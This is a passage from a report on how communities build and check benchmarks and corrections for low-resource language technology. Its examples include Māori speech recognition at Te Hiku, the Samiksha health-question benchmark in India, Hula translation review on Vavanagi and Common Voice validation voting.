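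| Language | Development sentences corrected (of 997) | Test sentences corrected (of 1,012) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| isiZulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |
| Xitsonga | none reported | 83 (8.2%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |

Some of the errors change the meaning completely. The Hausa translator took the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood literally and wrote about parents who had been planned. In isiZulu, the London street Whitehall became a white wall. A Northern Sotho sentence about a birth by Caesarean section implied that the baby had the operation.

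The Hausa reviewers suspected that someone had used machine translation to produce the benchmark's Hausa text. They ran the English through Google Translate and found few exact matches, but several of the same wrong word choices. This doesn't prove their suspicion, since Google Translate may have changed in the meantime. If they are right, a translation program scores higher on the benchmark when it repeats another program's mistakes.

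The reviewers probably treated the two parts of the Hausa data differently, since the two figures are so far apart. They corrected far fewer of the test sentences but changed the ones they corrected about twice as much, which suggests that they fixed only the worst ones. The 6.9% may therefore be an underestimate.

For the first 101 languages in FLORES, reviewers scored a 20% sample of each translation and accepted the translation if it scored at least 90 out of 100. The Hausa, Northern Sotho and isiZulu translations all passed. FLORES added Xitsonga later under a stricter procedure, but one in twelve Xitsonga test sentences still needed corrections.

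Most of the Northern Sotho text in FLORES was accurate, and the rest usually needed only small changes. Some of the corrections are debatable. The reviewers replaced *pabamente*, borrowed from English "pavement", with *tsela ya maoto*, though some Northern Sotho speakers presumably say *pabamente* every day. The reviewers were a handful of volunteers with university training in computing and linguistics, who can spot a wrong translation but have no obvious mandate to decide which loanwords are acceptable. The same is true of the Te Hiku staff who marked the Māori sentences, except that Te Hiku answers to five northern tribes and its elders asked it to make these tools.

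### How Te Hiku built Te Taumata

Te Hiku started with an unusual advantage because its radio station has broadcast interviews with native-speaking elders since the 1990s, mainly so that listeners could hear their language. Those recordings and the station's daily output now make up the largest archive in New Zealand's network of tribal radio stations.

The archive needed transcripts before anyone could use it as a test. At first the transcribers had no common spelling rules, so Te Hiku's language experts wrote guidelines on spelling, how to write numbers, what a verbatim transcript should include and where to look up unfamiliar words. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed it. When the audio was hard to make out, the two discussed the options and agreed on a text, drawing on what they knew about the speaker and the subject.

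The transcribers also had to decide where one utterance ends and the next begins. Elders speak slowly, and software can treat a pause for breath as the end of a sentence, while younger speakers run their sentences together. The transcribers split the recordings at complete thoughts instead of silences, and they kept the many one-word replies, such as *āe* ("yes"), that people give while someone else is talking.

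Te Hiku then chose speakers for several sub-benchmarks, each with its own error rate:

| Sub-benchmark | Speakers | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native Sound | Four people born before 1930 | Māori learned at home with little influence from English |
| Contemporary | Three women and three men, aged up to 65 | Adults who learned Māori later in life, and mostly younger people who learned it in immersion schools |
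| Bilingual | Three women and ten men | Switching between Māori and English |
| New Zealand English | Four women and four men | Local accents that commercial recognisers handle badly |

These add up to 31 people, but the paper's total is 37. The most likely explanation is that Te Hiku chose six speakers for each of the two contemporary groups.

Duncan and colleagues treat Native Sound as the most important of these. They want a recogniser that helps restore the way the elders spoke, so that second-language learners can aspire to it. Their four elders included both people who had worked in education, broadcasting or politics and people who mostly spoke Māori at home.

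Bilingual speech was the hardest to find, because people switch languages when they talk but rarely when they write. The best recordings came from community meetings and gatherings, where men do most of the public speaking, so the bilingual group has few women.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
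| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

The second row matters more than the first. FLEURS has only 421 different Māori sentences, which its four speakers read nearly three times each on average. In Te Taumata, elders talk about their upbringing, going to war and forgotten plants that relieve pain, and younger speakers discuss politics, entertainment and healthcare. Its roughly ten and a half hours of audio are small compared with training datasets, but the people who selected the recordings knew the archive, and often the speakers' families, well.

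### Better on elders, worse on FLEURS

The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser on this test fell from 27% for the first version to 10%. Te Taumata only measured this improvement. Over the same period, Te Hiku switched to a newer model design and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, according to Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*.

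As successive versions got better at transcribing the elders, they got steadily worse on the FLEURS benchmark. A developer who tested only on FLEURS would have concluded that the models were getting worse, and might have discarded the ones that were best at what Te Hiku wanted.

Duncan and colleagues suggest that this happened because FLEURS contains no speech like the elders'. That is plausible, but it could also have happened because FLEURS sentences are longer, more formal and full of foreign place names. Te Hiku also used the same archive for training and testing, so its models may be fitted to the archive's microphones and interview style as well as to native Māori. The result shows that the two tests measure different things, and which one a developer should care about depends on what the recogniser is for.

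Te Hiku had already answered that question by putting the restoration of the elders' speech ahead of convenience for today's users. Progress on Native Sound came with slightly worse results for bilingual speech and for contemporary first-language speakers. Te Hiku accepted this, even though it expects contemporary speakers to use the technology most often. A company would probably have looked at the average across all speakers and made the opposite choice. Neither choice is a technical error, but an outsider has no standing to make this kind of decision for Māori speakers.

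Results for Irish also show that changing the test can reverse a ranking. *BlasBench* (Raj, 2026) tested 12 recognisers on the Irish part of FLEURS and on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. On Common Voice, Microsoft's Azure had a word error rate of 22.2%, compared with 30.65% for the best open model, Meta's *Omnilingual ASR*. On FLEURS, Azure's rate rose to 57.5% and Meta's only to 39.09%. Models trained further on Common Voice had error rates 33 to 43 percentage points higher on FLEURS. Every version of OpenAI's Whisper exceeded 100% because it inserted so many words that nobody had said. Both collections consist of people reading aloud, so even together they are weak evidence of how well the recognisers handle Irish conversation.

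The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026), researchers in Ghana tested recognisers for three languages on Bible recordings and on young people's speech about health. The Twi recogniser's error rate was 54% on the Bible recordings and 62% on the health speech, while the Dagbani recogniser's fell from 75% to 56%. With only 50 samples in each set, smaller differences could be due to chance. A clinic could not have predicted either health result from the Bible score. The health tests also showed that none of the recognisers was accurate enough for a consultation.

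### When a lower error rate was not enough

Te Hiku doesn't decide whether to use a model based on word error rate alone, even on its own benchmark. Three or four data scientists and engineers study the numbers, two or three language specialists read the transcripts, and then the two groups meet. Leoni and colleagues describe a case where the groups reached different conclusions.

Te Hiku's recogniser tended to lose text when one speaker took over from another. The team trained a new version that mostly fixed this and had a lower error rate, but the language specialists noticed a new fault. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, although they write it with *wh*. Earlier models had handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes spelled such words as they sounded and split them in two, turning *whakamua*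 ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

Te Hiku held back the new version of the recogniser because it failed to recognise the northern pronunciation and would have misrepresented the people it was for. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense, but the team would have released it with that fault because either word gave a grammatical sentence.

The team suspected that the 930 hours of English they had added to the training data had trained the model to write *h* whenever a speaker pronounced one. They added about 90 hours of Māori with a lot of regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This solved the problem, and the error rate fell further. Te Hiku lost some time by waiting, but no accuracy, though the next such conflict may not end as well.

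### What outsiders can and cannot check

The northern specialists caught the fault because it affected their own dialect. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata leans towards the Māori of the far north, and they plan to add other dialects. Until they do, a recogniser could get worse at a feature of another region's speech without anyone at Te Hiku noticing. Speakers elsewhere would benefit from asking for their own sub-benchmark before relying on the 10% figure.

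They also can't check that figure by rerunning the test, because Te Hiku withholds it from outsiders to keep the recordings under the community's control. Te Hiku does collaborate with other people who work on Māori speech recognition, but it decides with whom.

Te Hiku ran versions of Whisper and one of Meta's earlier models on Te Taumata in 2023 and 2024. The companies have since released newer systems, so those comparisons are now mostly of historical interest. For more recent comparisons, the public mostly has to rely on FLEURS. In a 2025 table on its page *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, the voice-technology company ElevenLabs reports Māori word error rates on FLEURS of 15.6% for its own product, 36.5% for Whisper large-v3 and 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2. The table is an advertisement, and newer models exist. Even if its figures are all right, they measure only how well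 the products transcribe translated Wikipedia sentences, some of which the readers misread.

Other researchers make their own small tests. For *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026), a New Zealand team transcribed by hand one nine-and-a-half-minute recording of a man switching between English, Māori, Cantonese and Taishanese. That mixture would be hard to find in any public benchmark, but a test with one main speaker can only show whether a recogniser works for him.

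### Samiksha: asking people what they would ask

A speech test needs recordings and transcripts, whereas a chatbot test needs questions. Many existing questions in Indian languages are translations from English. One medical benchmark, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from entrance exams. A chatbot could do well on it and still be useless to a woman who can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the gynaecologist tells her mother everything.

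That woman's problem is one of the example questions in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Samiksha's pilot. Three organisations ran the pilot between June and August 2025. Karya, an Indian organisation that offers paid data work to people with few other opportunities, recruited the participants. The Collective Intelligence Project, which campaigns for public involvement in AI, came up with the community-centred design, and Microsoft Research India advised on methods.

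The researchers started with interviews at five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They had intended to collect model questions and answers, but the organisations had no time for that, so the interviews became open conversations. One organisation said its chatbot had not become popular because health workers would rather ask a colleague or search the web. Another said that people wanted to get information about sexual health privately and without stigma. The researchers grouped what they heard into eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older people, and wrote sample questions for each.

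The organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured a reassuring, even slightly optimistic reply that sends the person to a nearby clinic. Another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones.

For the second phase, Karya recruited five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each speaker wrote roughly 50 questions of the kind they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They were paid 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) per question and could skip any topic. Coordinators sent back questions that sounded like a textbook. The speakers produced 270 questions in each language, 810 in total. One writer had heard from a friend that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. Another asked what to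 do when the older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

An exam board probably wouldn't write either question. Both are as much about whom to believe as about medicine, and the second requires the chatbot to respond tactfully to a family quarrel.

In the third phase, the researchers put all 810 questions to three models: Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. A group of 23 native speakers, including 12 of the 15 writers, rated the answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria:

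- clarity and fluency
- helpfulness and relevance
- accuracy, going by general knowledge
- completeness without repetition

The raters recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They also compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. Qwen3 ranked first and Llama last, though all three models now have successors. The researchers also had AI models score the answers, and those scores agreed only weakly with the human ones.

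### Why Samiksha has no reference answers

Unlike most benchmarks, Samiksha deliberately provides no reference answers. Hamna and colleagues explain that writing reliable medical answers takes a lot of expert time and that they could not ask lay people to do it. They also argue that the questions are open-ended and depend on the asker's circumstances, so a single official answer would bring back the institutional viewpoint that the project was meant to avoid.

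An invented example in the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* illustrates the principled reason. A woman writes, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe but doesn't want him to go to jail. The chatbot replies in English with the relevant section of the domestic violence law. A benchmark that checks for the right law would give this reply full marks. A better answer might offer a confidential helpline where she can talk to a counsellor in her own language, or it might explain that a court can order her husband not to harm her without sending him to prison. Either could be right, but a test with one reference answer would penalise one of them.

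The argument is much weaker for other questions in the set. Someone with dengue asked whether eating papaya leaves helps, and someone with diabetes wanted to control it without medication. Answers to these questions can vary in tact, but some are medically wrong and could hurt someone. Without a reference answer, only a rater who already knows the correct answer can catch the mistake. The raters said they found accuracy hard to judge, even though the form asked only for their general impression, so a wrong answer that is confident and well written could easily get a "yes".

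One solution would be to use references only where they make sense. A doctor could list the dangerous errors for the papaya question, and lay raters could judge everything else. Hamna and colleagues similarly recommend a separate form on which experts would judge accuracy and safety.

### Where the community's influence ran out

The community shaped Samiksha's questions more than its criteria, which were clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Any chatbot company might have chosen the same four. The health organisations had asked for more specific things. Above all, they wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, because people rarely give the whole story at first. They also wanted answers that take a person's family and social situation into account. But the pilot tested only single replies to single questions, so a chatbot that asked for missing details would probably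 have scored lower on completeness.

The sample questions also influenced what people wrote. After one about snakebite, several people wrote about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues suspect that a sample question about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit prompted the question about papaya leaves. The invented questions were also less urgent than the ones people ask when something is wrong.

The researchers also had real questions from chatbot logs, which two organisations had shared with users' consent. The speakers translated 260 of these questions into each of the three languages, but the pilot left them all out of the evaluation and graded chatbots only on questions people imagined they might ask. The real questions came from longer conversations and made little sense alone, and some were too hard to translate. One user, for example, asked how to take "the shadow pill", which is probably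 Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow".

The 15 writers weren't a cross-section of India either. They were between 19 and 36 years old, so nobody of retirement age wrote the questions about caring for older people. Fourteen had an undergraduate or graduate education, and all used chatbots regularly. The health organisations were supposed to make up for this, since they work with poor and rural communities, but their representatives insisted that they were no substitute for the users themselves.

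These organisations also worked for free, while the people who wrote and rated questions were paid. Hamna and colleagues say they will develop a way to pay organisations as the project grows. Without pay, a small charity can spare a few hours for an interview but not the days needed to review the answers, so the people with the most experience have the least influence over the ratings.

### From three languages to eleven

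Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports that the partners presented results from a much larger version of Samiksha that December. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report in *Samiksha* that it has 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English, though the Collective Intelligence Project gives the total as more than 25,000. The questions cover health, law, finance and education. The researchers interviewed 14 organisations, again without paying them.

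In response to the pilot, the researchers stopped asking lay raters whether an answer was accurate and instead asked whether they would trust it completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it. Lay raters are better able to answer this question because it is about their own trust, but it measures only how trustworthy an answer seems, and a false answer can seem very trustworthy. The researchers also added a criterion for how well the answer reflected the rater's local context, and raters could say that nobody in their area would ask such a question.

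The local knowledge criterion separated the 14 models more than any other, with a gap of 0.30 between the best and worst on a scale from 1 to 3. Some models answered Bengali questions as if the person lived in Bangladesh. Asked about paying an electricity bill online, one recommended Bangladeshi payment services that are no use in India. This was partly due to the test, because the researchers hadn't told the models where the user was, but real users don't usually say which country they are in either.

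The overall scores are harder to interpret. The best model averaged 2.68 and the worst, OpenAI's GPT-5, about 2.43, a small difference. But GPT-5 came second when people compared two answers side by side. This may be because the individual ratings subtract points for each kind of fault, and a long answer has more room for faults, while in a direct comparison the fuller answer may look better. Whatever the cause, a ranking can change a lot depending on how the question is put, even when native speakers do all the judging. They rejected both answers in nearly a quarter of the comparisons, which would not be visible in a list of winners.

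Experts had only a limited role in the larger version. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, they reviewed a sample of the community's ratings and confirmed that experts and community members agreed. Bhat and colleagues describe smaller workshops, in which eleven experts from six organisations met online and discussed a small set of answers, mostly in English. These experts still noticed problems that a rating form could miss. For example, a participant from Nagaland, in India's north-east, pointed out that chatbots kept recommending careers in technology, while young people there generally hope to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work.

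All 11 languages are also large. Even Assamese, which has the least data, has many millions of speakers. The method needs dozens of people who can write and rate questions on a phone, and organisations that know what people in their communities ask. There is no obvious reason it couldn't work with five speakers of a small tribal language, but Samiksha hasn't tried this. Its partners are looking abroad instead. The Collective Intelligence Project reports interest from Brazil and Uganda, and a small trial in Sri Lanka.

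### Developers as users of the test

A community test has more influence if developers use it while they are still training a model. *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for Indian languages, followed Samiksha's method of collecting questions with the help of a nonprofit. The researchers gathered 4,399 questions in 11 languages and used them to compare versions of their models in 91,982 head-to-head comparisons. The results could therefore affect which version the researchers preferred.

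Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced a similar plan when it opened an office in Bengaluru. It is working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests that cover tasks such as farming advice and legal help. Experts from Indian nonprofits are contributing, including Digital Green, which works in agriculture, and Adalat AI, which works with the courts. Anthropic says it will use the results in developing future models and intends to publish the tests.

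Publishing the questions would let nonprofits use them to test Anthropic's competitors, or the next version of Claude, without asking permission. It would also let any developer train on them, which could raise scores without improving the answers for farmers or litigants. Karya's workers could write new questions every year, at 10 rupees each if the pilot's rate still holds, but someone would have to keep paying for them.

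## How speakers' corrections are collected, checked and acted on

A benchmark tests for the faults its makers thought of, and people who use a system soon find others. Many projects invite speakers to report these faults, but few explain what happens to a report afterwards. It does no good until someone decides whether the speaker is right and someone changes the system. A full correction cycle has six steps, and each tends to break in its own way:

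1. A speaker reports a fault. Often nobody does, because reporting takes more effort than putting up with the fault, especially if the form is in English or requires typing.
2. Someone records the report with its context and the speaker's dialect. A screenshot of a bad transcript is of little use if nobody kept the audio.
3. A person or group with standing in the community decides whether it is a fault and what the system should have produced. If nobody has this job, it falls to a developer who may not speak the language.
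4. Developers change the training data, the model or both. Reports pile up here when the money for retraining has run out.
5. The case joins a permanent test for all later versions. Without it, the next round of training can bring the fault back unnoticed.
6. Someone tells the reporter what happened. Skipping this costs nothing at first, but people who never hear back stop reporting.

### What to write down

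A record of the *haka mua* fault that Te Hiku's specialists caught in their recogniser might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| What the person said | The audio of the whole sentence |
| What the system produced | *haka mua* |
| What the reporter expected | *whakamua* |
| System version and date | Version 7, 3 March |
| Speaker's dialect and background | Far north, native speaker, aged 81 |
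| Consequence | The sentence makes no sense, and a search won't find it |
| Permission | Te Hiku may use the audio in tests but not in training |
| Decision, by whom and why | A fault, according to two northern specialists: speakers there say *h* but write *wh* |
| Change and reply | Team added regional recordings and phoned the reporter on 20 April |

The dialect is easy to leave out, but without it a reviewer from another region might conclude that the speaker had mispronounced the word.

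The reasons for a decision belong in the record because later reviewers will meet similar cases. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, want community evaluators to settle disagreements and document their reasons, instead of relying only on an outside majority vote. They also argue that a report should oblige the system's owner to repair the fault, and they propose repair logs and correction queues. Sometimes the right repair is to stop the system from transcribing certain speech, because a community may not want it transcribed at all, for reasons of privacy or cultural protocol. They haven't yet tried their framework on a system.

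Developers should also keep the faulty output after it is corrected. *bharatSetu* (2026) presents 984,764 English sentences with machine translations into 22 Indian languages, and a plan for correcting the translations. Corrected translations would be stored beside the machine translations under the same row number, so that researchers could train on each version and compare the results. Bad corrections could also be undone. Because all 22 translations in a row belong to the same English sentence, correcting the Tamil one would improve Tamil's pairing with every other language in that row. The corrections are only planned so far, and the released translations are uncorrected machine output.

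### Cycles that stop partway

People have been building tools to collect and check corrections for years. *ChrEnTranslate* (2021) describes a demonstration translator for Cherokee and English that collected corrections from ordinary users and authorised experts. Three volunteers tested it, and the team planned to recruit more experts. *Automatic Speech Recognition for the Basaà Language* (2026) includes Mahop, a prototype app for Basaà, a language of Cameroon. Contributors can upload recordings with transcripts, and validators can accept or reject them. The app's server still runs on a development machine, and the community is not yet using it to make corrections.

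*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), on speech recognisers for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, acknowledges that native speakers helped with particular problems only on an ad hoc basis. For example, a Kalenjin speaker confirmed that certain marks in the transcripts were annotators' notes about pauses and language switches, not spoken words. The paper recommends that future releases identify who defines acceptable spelling, how disagreements are settled, how contributors are credited and paid, and how users can report harmful or repeated errors.

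In Uganda, the nonprofit Sunbird AI asked volunteers to find faults in Sunflower, a pair of language models covering most of the country's languages. Some tested the models in person, and others looked for bad translations through an online campaign called #breakthesystem. They found that the models did badly on single words and slang, and sometimes answered in the wrong language. A question in Dopadhola, which has little training data, might get a reply in the related language Acholi. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) report in *Sunflower* that the team responded by writing extra training examples, which is more than most projects do with complaints. However, they give no scores from before and after, so it is hard to tell how many faults the new examples fixed. They still list several of the faults as limitations.

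### How Vavanagi works

Vavanagi, the Hula translation platform in Papua New Guinea, offers a more complete view of the checking. As Olewale and colleagues describe it, the work has four stages:

1. An administrator imports English sentences and turns them into translation tasks.
2. Translators, of whom there have been 77, write the Hula version and can attach a recording.
3. Four reviewers check that each translation is clear, culturally appropriate and consistent with other entries.
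4. The administrator exports the approved pairs for archiving and later use.

Reviewers who find a problem in a translation flag it and return the entry with a comment explaining what was wrong, instead of simply rejecting the translation. The translator or another reviewer can then submit a better version. The database keeps separate records for the English sentence, each translation, each review and each user, and it logs who changed what so that later readers can trace the decision.

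The community completed the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and the next 1,500 in three days. The collection now has more than 12,124 sentence pairs, containing 9,556 different Hula words. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences on the first attempt, 8% on the second and 1% after three or more.

Vavanagi's reviewers, though, correct people's work rather than a machine's. The community hasn't trained a model yet, so it hasn't reached steps 4 and 5 of the correction cycle, changing a model and testing it for old faults. The platform is good evidence that a small community can collect and review thousands of sentences quickly, but it isn't known whether those sentences will produce a good machine translator.

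### Quality or leniency

Olewale and colleagues take the 91% as a sign that reviewers and translators agree about quality. They have good reason to, because the sentences are easy, with a median length of eight words, and most of the translators live in the village, where Hula is still strong.

But lenient reviewers could produce the same figure. If 91% of first attempts are good and the reviewers judge every one correctly, they approve 91%. If only 80% are good, and the reviewers approve all of those and 55% of the bad ones, they also approve 91% (80% plus 11%), but about one in eight approved translations is wrong.

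The reviewers also run the translators' WhatsApp group, and it can be awkward to keep sending back a neighbour's work. The three percentages add up to 100, so they seem to cover only sentences that reviewers eventually approved and to leave out any still being revised.

Whether a review is lenient also depends on the community's criteria. The reviewers noticed many loanwords from Tok Pisin, one of the country's main common languages, such as *ketolo* for "kettle" and *lamepa* for "lamp". They described these as a sign of how speech in the village is changing, which makes sense if the aim is to record Hula as people speak it now. A purist would send the same words back for correction.

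The community could learn more about the quality of the reviews with little extra work. It could slip some deliberately wrong translations into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, or ask a Hula speaker from outside the group to review a random sample without seeing the first verdict. It could also compare the four reviewers' approval rates. A reviewer who approves 99% while the others approve 88% is either getting easier sentences or reading less carefully.

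### Separate validators

*AdiBhashaa* (Singh and Kumar, 2025) describes a project of the same name for four Indian tribal languages (Bhili, Mundari, Gondi and Santali). Researchers chose Hindi sentences from sources such as school materials and health messages, and experienced teachers or language activists translated them. A separate group of speakers from the same communities then checked each pair for accuracy, fluency and cultural sensitivity. The project produced 20,000 sentence pairs per language. Translators and validators resolved disagreements in discussion sessions, which also served as training in annotation and in spotting translation errors.

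The validators were often students or early-career researchers. This brings new people into the field, but a student may have to tell a respected teacher that a sentence is wrong, and may know the language less well than the teacher does. Discussion helps if the validator has written down a verdict first, because the disagreement is then on record even if the student gives way. Singh and Kumar don't report how often the two sides disagreed or who usually prevailed.

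Unlike Vavanagi, AdiBhashaa has trained models on its sentences, and these did consistently better than the same models without the extra training. This shows that having the data helps. To show whether checking helps too, the researchers would have to train one model on the sentences as first translated and another on the checked versions.

Other projects add a further layer of review. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), on speech data for Kenyan languages, had 5 to 40 validators per language, depending on the kind of recording, and 5 to 10 "super-reviewers" who audited their decisions. The project logged the decisions and sent feedback to contributors. Checkers also verified 10% of the transcripts a second time. For Vavanagi, rechecking 10% of sentences would add about 1,200 reviews, or 300 per reviewer, which seems manageable.

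During fieldwork in Bangladesh for *Oral to Web* (2026), researchers had a different speaker of the same language check the recordings, with 43 validators for 77 speakers. They later presented each finished dataset to community members for acceptance and corrected the errors of transcription, translation or cultural appropriateness that the members pointed out. This second review can catch problems that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss, such as a topic that should not be in the collection.

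### Common Voice: two votes out of three

Visitors to the website of Mozilla's Common Voice, rather than appointed validators, listen to clips that other volunteers recorded and vote on whether they match the text. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that two positive votes accept a clip and two negative votes reject it. If the first two votes disagree, a third decides, according to a Mozilla forum thread, *How clips validation works?*. The project's own description of its data, copied on ecosyste.ms in mid-2025, likewise defines a validated clip as one with at least two votes, more of them positive than negative.

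Sentences need the same two votes before anyone can read them aloud. In another thread, *Sentence Approval Upvotes*, a member of a small Swahili group reported making almost 1,000 approvals, but the site had published fewer than 200 sentences. Each sentence also needed another person's vote. The group had uploaded 35,000 sentences, so if the site chose them at random, two reviewers would seldom have seen the same one. A small group would get more sentences approved if all its members reviewed the same short list.

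Many recordings never get enough votes. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) lists the hours for each language in release 17, an older one:

| Language | Hours recorded | Hours validated | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bashkir | 268.2 | 257.8 | 96% |
| Basque | 672.4 | 273.5 | 41% |
| Hausa | 12.2 | 3.9 | 32% |
| Guarani | 27.6 | 3.7 | 13% |
| Bengali | 1,273.0 | 53.5 | 4% |

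Bengali has more than 200 million speakers and Bashkir roughly a million, so the number of speakers doesn't explain the backlog. Presumably someone organised the reviewing in Bashkir as well as the recording.

In release 24, about 1.57 million of the 2.4 million Pashto clips had not yet been accepted or rejected. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) stresses that these clips are unchecked, not necessarily bad. Voters had accepted 94% of the rest. Matching a recording to a text is easier than judging a translation, but the figure suggests that high pass rates like Vavanagi's are fairly normal when volunteers check each other's work.

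Common Voice publishes all the clips, sorted by status, and removes a clip only if the user asks. It also publishes a list of sentences that contributors have flagged, which language communities requested to help with their own quality control. People who may know the language better can then see these reports, but someone still has to act on them.

### What a majority vote adds

The case for voting rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose three reviewers each give the right verdict with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if any two are right and the other is wrong:

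Probability that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers vote independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972). If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time (0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648). Voting therefore removes most of the mistakes good reviewers make but few of those weak reviewers make. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because they are judging a dialect they don't know, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

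Common Voice stops after two matching votes, which saves work without changing these results, since a third vote couldn't overturn them. When reviewers are right 90% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of items, so an item needs 2.18 votes on average.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Reviewers are independent if one reviewer's mistake on an item doesn't change the chance that the others will get it wrong. Learners who had the same teacher or textbook are likely to make the same mistakes. If three learners are each right 90% of the time, but all three share half of their mistakes, they will all be wrong together on 5% of items. The majority will then be right about 94% of the time, instead of the 97% expected if their mistakes were independent. Adding more learners from the same class can't raise that figure above 95%. If they share all their mistakes, the majority will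 be right 90% of the time, the same as a single learner.

Shared mistakes are also hard to notice, because the votes are unanimous. Many learners of Māori learn to pronounce *wh* like an English *f*. Three of them might listen to a northern elder reading *whakarongo* with an *h* and all vote that the recording doesn't match the text. The system would then reject the elder's clip, and a recogniser trained only on validated clips would be trained on less of the speech Te Hiku most wants it to recognise. One northern speaker's vote would be more reliable here than ten learners' votes, but it would help only if the system could give it more weight.

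### Murrayarra and language reference groups

First Languages Australia, the national body for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages, has tried to help communities set up this kind of judgement for themselves. In 2019 and 2020 it worked with researchers at the Australian National University and Charles Darwin University to find out how language communities evaluate the technologies they develop. One outcome was its evaluation toolkit *Murrayarra*, whose name means "speak out" in Wiradjuri, the language of project researcher Linda Blake.

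The toolkit is a series of reflective questions for communities to discuss. The project aimed to help them evaluate a tool while they are building it as well as at the end. The toolkit has four foundations. A community should have clear ways of communicating internally, including a new or existing language reference group. It should own the decisions about how and when to develop and use language materials. It should train its own members to maintain the tools. It should also work out what success means at different stages, since this will vary with the state of the language.

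A language reference group, a standing group that people can consult about their language, could take the third step in a correction cycle. If a learner reports that an app uses the wrong word for "aunt", the group can say whether the word is wrong, belongs to another family's dialect, or is one that only certain people should use. A vote among website visitors couldn't establish this. The group probably shouldn't see every typing error. Ordinary validators can deal with clear mistakes and pass on cases that concern dialect, meaning or cultural rules.

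Murrayarra poses questions for reflection and doesn't produce a score, so it can't show that one tool is better than another. It also doesn't bind outside companies. It is more useful to a community that already controls its tool and wants to decide what to fix.

### Paying people without wearing them out

Vavanagi pays translators 0.10 kina (a little over 2 US cents) per sentence from its prize fund. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina (roughly US$300). Members in towns contribute between 10 and 100 kina to the fund, and since 10 kina pays for 100 sentences, donors can easily see what their money buys.

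Paying by the sentence encourages people to work fast, as does the platform's leaderboard. This makes the reviewers more important, but Olewale and colleagues don't mention paying them. If a community does pay reviewers, it should pay the same for a returned entry as for an approved one, because otherwise the quickest way to earn money is to approve everything. In *COACT*, a roadmap for community-centred language AI, Petti, Claus and colleagues call for protecting annotators' labour rights. They also point out that users may not want the responsibility of maintaining a technology.

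With four reviewers for 12,124 sentences, each had about 3,000 to check. To keep up with the batch that translators finished in three days, each reviewer would have had to check 125 sentences a day. Requiring two reviews of every sentence, as Common Voice does, would have doubled the load. If a language has only a few elderly fluent speakers, they may also be needed for teaching and ceremonies, and reviewing thousands of sentences about household objects is a poor use of their time. Younger speakers can remove the obvious mistakes first. A project can also record the elders' decisions and reasons to avoid asking them the same question twice.

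### Speakers who don't write the language

Requiring typed corrections excludes many of the people who know a language best. Some Hula elders are not used to writing Hula, so Vavanagi's developers plan to let them answer by voice alone and have younger speakers type out the recordings.

Collecting speakers' corrections can take a lot of work. In Mali, where schooling is in French, few of the millions of people who speak Bambara can write it. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) reports how long ten native speakers took to correct a machine's transcripts of 53 hours of speech. Correcting an hour of speech took about 36 hours at home, where power cuts and poor internet slowed people down, and about 30 hours under observation in an office. A professional typically needs 3 to 6 hours to transcribe an hour of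 English from scratch. Most of the Bambara transcribers had been studying the written language for less than three years, although all who answered a survey had a university education.

If transcribing an hour of speech takes 30 hours, a 30-second voice message takes 15 minutes. A project that receives a hundred such messages a week would need 25 hours a week for transcription. It would take less time to have a reviewer listen to each message and record only the decision, and to transcribe just the cases that will go into a test.

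### When people stop complaining

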